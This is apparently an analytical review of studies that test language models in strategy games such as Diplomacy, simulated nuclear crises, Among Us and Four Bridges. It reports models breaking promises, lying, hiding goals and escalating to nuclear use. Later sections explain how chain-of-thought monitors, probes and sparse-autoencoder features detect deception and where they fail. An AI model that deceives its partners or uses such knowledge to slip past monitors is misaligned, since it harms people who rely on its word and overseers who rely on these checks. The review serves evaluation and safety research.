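Duffy and colleagues also measured how often models broke their promises. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises France made in its messages, and another compared each promise with the orders France wrote next. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The share also varied a great deal with the kind of promise.

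| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Non-aggression or protection | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

They call these betrayal rates, but a broken promise isn't always a betrayal. Suppose Italy's model promises Germany that it will attack Marseilles, and its army then stays in Piedmont. The same outcome could have three causes. The model may never have meant to attack, which would be deception. It may have meant to attack, then changed its plan when it learned in the third round of negotiation that Austria was about to enter Venice. That change might even be good planning. Or it may have tried to attack but made a clerical error, writing an order that the engine rejected, after which the harness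 made the army hold.

The table helps somewhat in telling them apart. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a correct order for the right unit at the right moment. The harness makes this unusually hard because its list of possible orders leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model has to work those orders out itself. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict their freedom, but the same pattern would appear if models failed more often at difficult orders.

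A promise not to attack is different, because a model usually has to write a valid order to break it. Kimi-K2 broke 49% of its defensive promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 19%, while their rates for joint attacks were almost the same. Promises about joint attacks are easy to break, and they made up nearly twice as large a share of Kimi-K2's promises as of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash and still broken each kind at its own rate, its overall rate would have fallen only from 51% to 48%. So the gap between these two models probably reflects a difference in their willingness to attack a partner, even if the overall rates overstate how often either set out to deceive.

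The judges add uncertainty of their own. The instructions to the first judge treat suggestions that begin with "Let's" as promises, along with conditional offers, so France might appear to have broken its word when the other side never met the condition. The second judge looked only at the next set of orders. As a check, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three settings of randomness. The judgements agreed 84% of the time, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

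κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. With these figures p<sub>e</sub> is 0.68, so judges who handed out the same labels at random would still have agreed about two-thirds of the time. All three judges were also the same model. A mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently would raise their agreement, and human judges might well have disagreed with all three.

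The harness already collects a record that could help explain broken promises. Before writing its orders, each model states in a private summary which of the agreed moves it intends to carry out. If Italy's model told Germany it would attack Marseilles but wrote in its summary that it would not, it was probably deceiving Germany. If it wrote that it would attack and then ordered something else, it probably changed its plan. Rejected orders would identify the clerical failures. The summary is only the model's own account of its intentions, written after the promise, so it can't settle every case, but it would be better evidence than the orders alone.

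One of Kimi-K2's own games shows how useful such records can be. Playing France in 1906, it threatened to invade Italy, played by Devstral-Small, unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in 1908. Kimi-K2's diary describes the army in Tuscany as well placed to threaten Italy and to move on Rome. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, even though it could have defended itself. Russia eliminated it by the end of 1905.

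Duffy and colleagues think that Kimi-K2 somehow assesses how strong its opponent is. These two games can't show that, because the country and the position changed along with the opponent. Kimi-K2 might equally have surrendered Constantinople because it planned badly, or because o3 was the more persuasive of the two. Replaying the Turkish position with Devstral-Small as Russia would at least show whether the opponent mattered.

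### How much of the planning is in the prompt?

Early in the project, Duffy and colleagues noticed that models wasted turns by ordering their units to hold. They rewrote the prompt three times, more forcefully each time. In the first rewrite, they told models to support their own attacks before their allies'. In the second, they called nearly every hold a wasted turn and pointed out that even a failed attack forces the enemy to defend. In the third, they claimed that players who hold never win, required the model to name the centres it would capture, and added more examples of support orders.

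The share of hold orders that Mistral-Small wrote fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then to 40.8% and 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt. With the last prompt, it won 9 of 10 and captured nearly twice as many centres. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The measurements cover too few models to support the claim in Every's article about the project, *To improve LLMs coach them like athletes in an arena*, that anyone can use this method, which it calls coaching, to improve any language model dramatically.

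A tester who had seen only the first ten games would have called Devstral-Small a poor planner. Perhaps it could plan all along and the original prompt failed to bring this out, or perhaps the researchers did part of the planning themselves when they worked out that attacking works and wrote that into the prompt. The win rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the score measures the model and its prompt together, and models may rank differently under another prompt. The advice to attack may also work only against weak opponents. Many of the smaller models hold with more than half of their units, and nearly any attack against them will gain something.

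To bias the models as little as possible, Duffy and colleagues used plainer prompts for the ranking. But the standard prompt in their appendix has instructions for every power to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, so even the baseline includes some strategic advice.

Smaller changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. In replays of one phase with Devstral-Small in every seat, adding an explanation of support orders with 12 worked examples barely improved the model's support orders but did improve its moves. Leaving out the history of earlier orders also helped, because the model tended to copy them, although a human player plans better with that history.

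The main difficulty in measuring an interaction is that a prompt about orders can also change how a model treats its allies. A model that supports its own attacks first has less support to give others, and will probably break more promises. Duffy and colleagues don't report broken promises separately for each prompt, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

Their harness could still support a much better controlled experiment than the comparison of o3 with Kimi-K2, because the same network could be used in every condition. One small model would play France against the same opponents in four conditions, with either the original or the aggressive prompt, and with or without messages. Tracking promises in the games with messages would reveal the side effect. A full game with a model of this size costs about a dollar, so 200 games per condition would cost roughly $800.

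### Runs with newer models

All the models in the ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists scores for 15 models, some of them released later in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, o3 has 58%, Claude Opus 4.5 has 57% and Kimi-K2 has 53%. The listing doesn't identify the opponents or explain how many games were played or what the percentages measure, so these small gaps mean little. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a continuing league for programs driven by language models, has reached round 475. An interaction study needs games in that quantity, but every game in the league includes free-text messages before each movement phase, so there are no silent games to compare them with.

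Imran varied communication by having language models play Coup, a card game in which players bluff about the cards they hold, with and without open discussion. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did best in both conditions, although upsets were common, and games with discussion lasted slightly longer. If discussion had changed which models did best, that would have been strong evidence of an interaction. The fact that the same models stayed ahead doesn't show there was no interaction, because discussion could still have widened or narrowed their lead considerably.

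Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, tested the most recent models on a different game, Blood on the Clocktower. A secret evil team kills the other players one by one while the good team tries to work out whom to execute. The evil players have to agree on a story, keep it consistent with information that hasn't yet come out, and convince the others. Patel reports that models now carry out elaborate joint schemes of this kind, but that their long-range strategy still has clear limits. According to Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, GPT-6 Astra finished 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 after 386 games. In a two-player game, a lead of that size would mean winning about 92% of the time.

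That rating combines scheming, lying and detecting lies, so it can't show which of these GPT-6 Astra does best, or whether one depends on another. According to Blanco, Patel's bill was $20,000, or about $52 a game. At that price, 200 games in each of four conditions would cost more than $41,000.

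## What do simulated crises show about forecasting, signalling and acting together?

A win rate would be easier to interpret if every player had to write down, each turn, what it expected its opponent to do and what it intended to do itself. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected this kind of record from language models playing the leaders of two nuclear powers. The record lists forecasts, signals and actions separately, so a researcher can check each against the others. But Payne never varied one capability, such as forecasting, while holding the others fixed, and the tournament had only 21 games. We can therefore learn a good deal from it about how the three models played, but it gives little evidence on whether better forecasting improves a model's decisions.

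### Two earlier crisis games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every copy wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran this ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear use was rare except by a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which chose it for about 7% of its actions.

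*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. The game had two moves, and the first did not affect the second, so players could not benefit from planning ahead.

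In neither experiment did a player have to commit itself to a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

### One turn of a nuclear crisis

Payne's players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all well behind today's best models. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state has more nuclear weapons and the other has a much larger army. Each turn, both leaders choose at the same time from 30 options. Payne scores these from −95 (complete surrender) through 0 (return to the starting positions), 100 (all-out conventional war) and 450 (a tactical nuclear strike) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The models see the options' descriptions but not their scores. With some exceptions for nuclear threats, whoever picks the higher-scoring option gains territory in proportion to the difference in scores,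 and a territorial lead of five points wins outright.

Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows the procedure. The scenario had a limit of 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 was behind.

Each model first reflects on the situation and judges whether its opponent's signals have matched the opponent's actions. It also rates how well it and its opponent forecast, judge credibility and understand their own reasoning. Next it forecasts the opponent's move. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold and launch an all-out conventional attack, while GPT-5.2 expected a large nuclear attack from Gemini. Each model then writes a public signal, chooses a private action that may differ from the signal, and explains how the action fits its forecast. GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action. Random accidents also raise 5% to 15% of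 nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. One such accident turned GPT-5.2's strikes into an attack on Gemini's cities (1000), and Gemini lost.

The record allows five comparisons.

| Entries compared | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Forecast and the opponent's move | How well the model reads its opponent |
| Self-rating and forecast error | Whether it knows how well it forecasts |
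| Forecast and its own action | Whether it acts on what it expects |
| Signal and its own action | Whether it does what it announces |
| Threat and the opponent's next move | Whether its announcements change anyone's behaviour |

Payne reports numbers for the first, fourth and fifth of these. For the other two, the evidence consists mainly of quotations.

### Forecasts and self-assessment

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
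|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average amount by which opponents exceeded the forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games won | 67% | 50% | 33% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met, and Gemini expected more. Claude had almost no bias in either direction.

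GPT-5.2's average error probably makes it look better at forecasting than it is. About 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts come from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went above 125, and a player that cautious is easy to predict. If its error averaged 20 points in that game, it averaged about 128 in the others. Being wrong by one step also produces a much larger error in a game that has already turned nuclear, because most conventional options on the scale are 10 points apart, while the nuclear ones are up to 150 apart.

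Models made some of the worst forecasting errors after they had noticed the danger. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It then predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat, but GPT-5.2 attacked.

Payne quotes the models' self-assessments at length but doesn't compare their ratings of their own forecasting with their forecast errors. The quotations suggest that admitting a weakness did little to correct it. Claude, playing against itself, wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it moved to 850, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to make better predictions. Payne chose these passages from some 780,000 words of reasoning, so readers can't tell how typical they are. Payne has published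 the data, so anyone could calculate whether the models forecast better on the turns when they rated themselves highly.

### Signals the opponent sees too late

Payne specifies that neither player in this game sees the other's signal until the next turn, when the action is displayed beside it. A leader who signals restraint and then attacks therefore can't mislead the other side about that attack, only about what to expect later. Elsewhere, though, Payne calls signals a way of communicating within the turn, which is hard to reconcile with this delay.

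In Payne's simulations, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when it acted below 200. Between 200 and 500, they matched 27% of the time and went further than Claude had signalled 70% of the time. Above 500, they went further 60% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake in order to exploit it later.

The way Payne measured a match would produce some of this pattern by itself. Any action within 50 points of the signal counts as a match, so a player can announce military exercises (40), order strikes deep inside enemy territory (90) and count as honest. Among the nuclear options, however, a change of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to group the turns by the action taken. A player whose signals were imprecise would then seem to exceed its signals at the top of the scale, because the highest actions include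 the turns on which it went further than planned. Grouping the turns by signal would be an easy way to check this. Still, some of the gaps between Claude's signals and actions are too large for these effects to explain. On turn 40 of one game, it signalled 175 and played 850.

Accidents also complicate the record. Payne lists GPT-5.2's last turn against Gemini as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000, and describes it as a strike that exploited a reputation for not following through. But GPT-5.2 had both announced and chosen 725, and an accident raised the action to 1000.

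The nearest thing to persuasion in these games is the conditional threat, which promises a response if the opponent does something. Payne counted 285 of these threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). This figure can't show whether the threats worked unless it is compared with the rate of de-escalation on turns when nobody made a threat. After an accident, only the affected player knew that the escalation was unintended. The instructions prompted it to consider telling the other side, which might have calmed things down, but no model ever did.

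### How often the models went nuclear

In 20 of the 21 games at least one player reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 16 at least one reached 850. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident. No model chose any of the eight options below zero, even when losing badly.

The count of tactical use is slightly too high because it includes every player who passed 450, even one who threatened cities at 850 without firing anything. Payne notes that players made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The refusal to make concessions is less puzzling because, under the scoring rule, a player that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes more.

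Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models with single questions instead of a wargame. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five responses in each of 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. At first sight, these results look very different from the wargame's, and a tester might conclude that the wargame brought out aggression that the questions missed.

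But 20 out of 21 is a rate per game, and each game has about 31 choices. Leaving out final turns, Payne counts 28 choices of 450 or more, out of roughly 616. Even if both players had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the share would be below 11%. The wargame also shows how a small risk becomes a near certainty when it is repeated enough times. A player with an independent 5% chance of crossing the line at each choice would cross it in four games out of five if it made all 31 choices. For single decisions, the results of the wargame and the questions therefore differ much less than the headline figures suggest.

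### Did better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Payne suggests that forecasting well helped the models win, and points to Claude, which forecast best and won most often. The three models rank in the same order on forecast accuracy and games won. But two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and these models differ in much besides forecasting. The order also doesn't hold in the games with deadlines, where GPT-5.2 won 75% and Claude 33%. Payne doesn't report forecast accuracy separately for those games, so we can't tell whether Claude forecast worse in the ones it lost.

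A turn-by-turn analysis could use about 650 forecasts, but the scoring rule would distort it. Suppose Claude forecasts 100 and plays 125, and GPT-5.2 plays 850. GPT-5.2's move causes both the 750-point error in Claude's forecast and Claude's loss of territory. Large errors and heavy losses would therefore be correlated even if Claude had ignored its forecast.

The rule also means that forecasting should help some players much more than others. To gain ground, a player has to know how high its opponent will go and be willing to go higher. A player that forecast perfectly but never went above 125 would still lose to an opponent that did. Forecasting and willingness to escalate should therefore interact. GPT-5.2's games without deadlines are consistent with this, since the model forecast fairly well, held back and lost all four games against the other models. These games don't establish the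 interaction, because nobody varied either factor.

Simpler games provide more direct evidence that models make poor use of what they have worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used the internal activity of three open models to estimate what each had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a form of poker. Acting optimally on those inferences would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, so better forecasts alone might have changed little for them. These models are small and the games involve no long crisis, so the 95% figure doesn't carry over to Payne's players.

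Payne's logs would support a proper test of how forecasts affect the territory a model gains. Because both sides move at once, the opponent's recorded move on a given turn stays the same whatever the model does. An experimenter could replay the model's decision many times, giving it its own forecast, the opponent's true move or a false forecast, and compare the territory it gains in each case. Running these replays with and without an instruction to avoid escalation would measure how much the instruction changes the forecast's effect.

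### What changed when there was a deadline

Payne's best-known result looks like an interaction between the model and the time limit. Claude won 100% of its open-ended games and 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won 0% and 75%. The changes in their win rates differ by 75 − (−67) = 142 percentage points, which is a very large effect, but it is based on few games.

| Pairing | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
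|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | Claude won 3–0 | GPT-5.2 won 3–0 |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude won 3–0 | Claude won 2–1 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | Gemini won 1–0 | GPT-5.2 won 3–2 |

Claude's percentages therefore come from six games in each condition, and GPT-5.2's from four and eight. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time for either model. The two results also overlap, because the models played each other in six of these games, so a win for one was a loss for the other. In the remaining games, Claude's record changes between conditions from three wins in three games to two in three, and GPT-5.2's from no wins in one game to three in five. An experimenter would need about 55 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 75%.

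GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed. It played Gemini, the weakest of the three, in one of its four open-ended games and in five of its eight games with a deadline. Claude faced each rival three times in each condition.

A bigger problem is that the scenarios changed along with the deadline. The open-ended games used a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising power and a declining one. The games with a deadline used a race for minerals, a military standoff, a feared first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. In the first-strike scenario, Payne tells both leaders that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In the regime scenario, Payne tells them that all options must be considered, and mentions the nuclear taboo in the same sentence. A model might well become more aggressive after reading this even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot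 fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenarios' content, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

Some evidence supports that view. GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in the mineral race and the standoff, where the wording was milder, but only two of four in the scenarios about survival. In the single-question test, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to each crisis, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. With these added, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often. However, the questions involved no opponent and no losing position, so the same words could matter more in a game.

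The models' actions are better evidence than their wins, because one player's escalation doesn't automatically reduce the other's. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly. Something in the deadline games clearly affected GPT-5.2 far more than the others. Payne thinks its training taught it a restraint that gives way when defeat is certain. Ordinary planning could also explain part of the change, since a player who strikes on the last turn doesn't have to fear retaliation.

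Playing the same scenario with and without the time limit would show whether the limit changes a model's behaviour. Payne lists no scenario under both conditions, although one passage describes GPT-5.2 holding back in the first-strike scenario in early rounds without an enforced deadline. If there were more than a few such games, their results would be more informative than the headline percentages, but they would still show an interaction between a model and its situation. An experimenter would also have to vary the forecasts to learn whether the deadline changed how GPT-5.2 used them.

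### Data about models or about crises?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie both use wargames to study nuclear crises. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they call it a category error to try to learn about war from games between language models. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, with the players' discussion afterwards as valuable as their moves, while games between language models provide data about language models. They also find the models' escalation unsurprising, because the models learned from a literature full of threats and resolve, with little about how to accept defeat, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons.

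This is a serious limit for strategy. A planner who wants to know whether a threat would make a human government back down learns little from how Claude responded to one, and running more games would only measure Claude's behaviour more precisely. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison supports the objection, since even the models that resembled the experts overall differed from them on particular actions. However, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that tabletop exercises led to the same conclusion as AI games about when nuclear use is most plausible. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the human players and the models had learned from the same books.

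The objection matters much less when the purpose is to test AI, because the model is then the thing being studied. If GPT-5.2 underestimates its opponents, we learn something about GPT-5.2 even if Kennedy would have acted differently. Panda and Reddie accept this use. Testers still have to check whether the model behaves the same way in other kinds of game.

In the games League and Dawson (2026) ran for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two nuclear-armed states played by AI kept finding ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. A player used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and each version ran only a few times, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's games mattered. They propose a few hundred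 runs with one model and one scenario, using the four-condition design again to vary both the source of the goals and the form of the moves.

### Does writing a forecast change the next move?

Payne's method may affect the choices it records, because each model reads its own forecast before it decides and must justify its action in relation to it. A model that acts below the level it expects from its opponent must explain why this is the best strategy, and one that acts at or above that level must explain why it accepts the risk. This might make a model think harder about its opponent, or the model might just match the number it has written down. GPT-5.2 expected a large nuclear attack on turn 19 and called its own strikes a "matching move". Payne played no games without the forecasting step, so it is unclear whether the forecast caused the choice.

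Other experiments suggest that forcing a model to forecast may change how it plays without making it play better. When Lamparth and colleagues made their models write out a discussion between the players before choosing, the choices became more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human experts, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced a model's actions more strongly than beliefs it held only internally, but did not consistently raise its payoffs.

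An experimenter can measure forecasting without this interference by asking for the forecast in a separate call and leaving it out of the prompt for the decision. This works because a language model carries nothing over between calls unless a program passes it on. Running the same positions with the forecast included would show how much it changes the action. A third version, with an equally long, irrelevant text in place of the forecast, would control for prompt length. If the models chose more escalatory actions only when the prompt included their own forecasts, some of the escalation in Payne's tournament would have come from the questions Payne asked them.

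## Can a player's reasons be read while it plays?

Payne's models wrote down a forecast before every move, but the forecast may not have been the reason for the move. Interpretability methods try to find the actual reason, and a wargame is a difficult test for them. A Diplomacy player can gain centres by making promises it doesn't mean to keep, so some of what it writes is meant to mislead. Its aims also change with the position. For example, Germany's player may sincerely intend in the spring to stay out of Tyrolia, but want Venice by the autumn.

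A game lets a researcher compare the intention a method detected with what the player later did. To rule out a later change of mind, the researcher can save the position just after the model promises to stay out of Tyrolia, then have it write its orders 50 times before it learns anything new. If it enters Tyrolia in 48 of the 50, it probably never meant to keep the promise.

### What the model writes

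The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to collect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives three reasons why it may not reflect the model's reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards. The text may help the model compute without describing the computation. Or the model may encode information in words that seem harmless.

In one common test, the experimenter plants a hint in a question and checks whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Position* (2026) describes another test that would work well in a wargame. The experimenter changes the reason presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. Suppose Germany's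 model writes that it is moving to Burgundy because Italy has promised to attack Marseilles. The experimenter deletes Italy's promise and replays the turn. If the model moves to Burgundy just as often, the promise didn't decide the move.

Two models can fail in the same way but give very different reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when they object to its content. In 65% of its reasoning, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was overriding the task. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully 81% of the time. The paper treats Claude's pattern as the more dangerous for a monitor because the reasoning looks responsible. But Claude's reasoning may well have stated the true cause of its answer, which GPT-4o's did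 not. A monitor that knew the original instruction could have detected Claude's departure from the source from its reasoning alone.

These are old models, and there is no standard figure for current ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some, but use different methods. Training can also make the problem worse, because pressure on the chain of thought may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to several incidents in which developers accidentally applied such pressure while training frontier models.

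### What the activations contain

The other two methods use activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one point in the network, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples of honest and dishonest text, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe can fail by learning something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples, such as an instruction to play a dishonest character.

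A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to train. It converts the activations x into a much longer list,

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training favours lists that are mostly zeros but still allow x to be reconstructed. Each entry in z is a candidate feature. Another language model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "deception". This label is a guess about what the passages have in common, and a feature that is active when a model reads about fraud may be inactive when the model commits it.

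Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest statement. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can make a detector sound more useful than it would be in a game, where someone has to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms. If the scores of lies and honest statements formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 45% of lies at an AUROC of 0.94 and about 83% at 0.99.

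### Among Us and Secret Agenda

In *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), language models played a text version of the party game of that name. Five crewmates complete tasks while two secret impostors kill them, and the players hold meetings to vote out suspects. The prompts contained only the rules, with no suggestions for how to deceive. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each step for lying and for deception. The researchers defined these separately, so an impostor who changes the subject with a true remark is deceiving but not lying.

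Golechha and Garriga-Alonso read activations halfway through Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. A probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest answers from outside the game had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. These results are impressive, but the labels make them hard to interpret. They note that the deception label correlates very strongly with being an impostor, and each player's instructions state its role. They acknowledge that the probe may partly have detected who was an impostor instead of which statements were deceptive. A stricter test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's honest statements. Diplomacy would suit this test because every power has the same goal and no player is assigned the role of liar.

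DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They wrote a fake history of a game based on Secret Hitler and placed the model at the decisive moment, when it is secretly the Fascists' leader and the other players ask which side it is on. Each of the 38 models they tested lied at least once in its 2 to 30 trials. The researchers then looked up sparse autoencoder features with relevant labels in a small Gemma model. One feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active during the lies. Four others, with labels such as "deception and betrayal", were inactive during most of the lies. The main text gives no false-alarm rates, so the secrecy feature might also be active in honest play.

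The two papers agree that labels are unreliable. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested ten features that had separated honest from dishonest answers in another dataset. The best two had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.85, but four features with labels about honesty or accuracy scored exactly 0.5. One labelled "contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.18, so it was usually more active in crewmates than in impostors. Perhaps it responds to talk about deception, and crewmates often talk about it. Anyone who chose features by their labels alone, as DeLeeuw and colleagues did, would have picked several useless ones. Probes avoid this problem because nobody has to label what they detect.

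DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in a second task, where a model could make an illegal stock trade. The features separated responses that made the trade from refusals. But the most useful ones concerned quantities in structured data and code for executing trades, so they may simply reflect that a trade took place.

Both teams also tried to make a model more honest by strengthening or weakening individual features, and both failed. In *The Secret Agenda*, suppressing features for deception didn't stop the model from lying, though suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

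Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, succeeded with a different kind of steering. They took a direction that other researchers had extracted from honest and dishonest behaviour and applied it to Qwen3.6-27B in a game with an incentive to deceive. As they increased the strength, the share of games in which the model deceived others fell from 86% to 0%. The problem in the earlier studies may therefore have been choosing features by their labels, more than steering itself. The honest model also got the best result in only 27% of games, down from 80%. Casey and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to its honesty, because opponents who knew the truth could act on it first, but they can't rule out some loss of ability.

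### Deception without a false statement

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, some of them from the Among Us game. They avoid the question of intent by detecting only statements that the model believes to be false. Sometimes the transcript is enough to show that the model believes a statement is false, as when an impostor whose instructions state its role claims to be a crewmate. When nothing in the transcript contradicts the statement, such as a promise by Germany's player to stay out of Tyrolia, a researcher needs evidence about what the model believed when it wrote it.

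Their probes learned almost entirely from lies of the first kind but could detect many of the second. In one test, they trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny having this goal. The probe caught 94% of these false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. But when the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the model may not believe it has the goal when it adopts that persona. A similar problem could arise in a wargame if a model plays the Kaiser so thoroughly that it doesn't represent his bluffs as its own false statements.

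*Rift* (2026) tested Qwen-7B and Phi-3 in a bluffing game where the models knew the answer to a question but could win only by making the user believe something false. The models invented the lies themselves. A measure computed from their activations was higher for every lie than for a truthful answer to the same question in a cooperative game, even when the model was told to hide its deception. However, the two games also had different instructions, so the measure may have detected the instruction to bluff rather than the lying itself. Comparing the lies with truthful answers given after the same instruction would be more informative. The sample was also small, with 24 lies from Qwen and 11 from Phi-3.

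A detector of false statements may find very little in some games. In Four Bridges, four players choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't share it, and players in the fourth lose a point. Only one player knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Casey and colleagues ran 392 games with eight frontier models, and the informed player deceived the others in 73% of them. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

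In most of this deception, the player proposed the bad room to someone else or stayed silent while others planned to enter it. Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 games in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. When they told everyone that one player knew the bad room, deception became much rarer in six of the eight models, but the number of games in the false-statement category rose to 42. In 39 of these, the informed player denied having the information when asked. A probe for false statements would probably have missed most of the deception in the first version and had far more false statements to detect in the second. The probe's measured usefulness therefore depends on what the opponents know, even if the probe and the player stay the same.

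Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things as deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a study of the party game Mafia, uses the broadest definition and counts everything a mafia member says as a lie.

| Study | What counts as deception | Main weakness of the label |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Text* | Anything a mafia member says | Counts true statements as lies |
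| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | A high score from a judge model | Closely follows the player's role |
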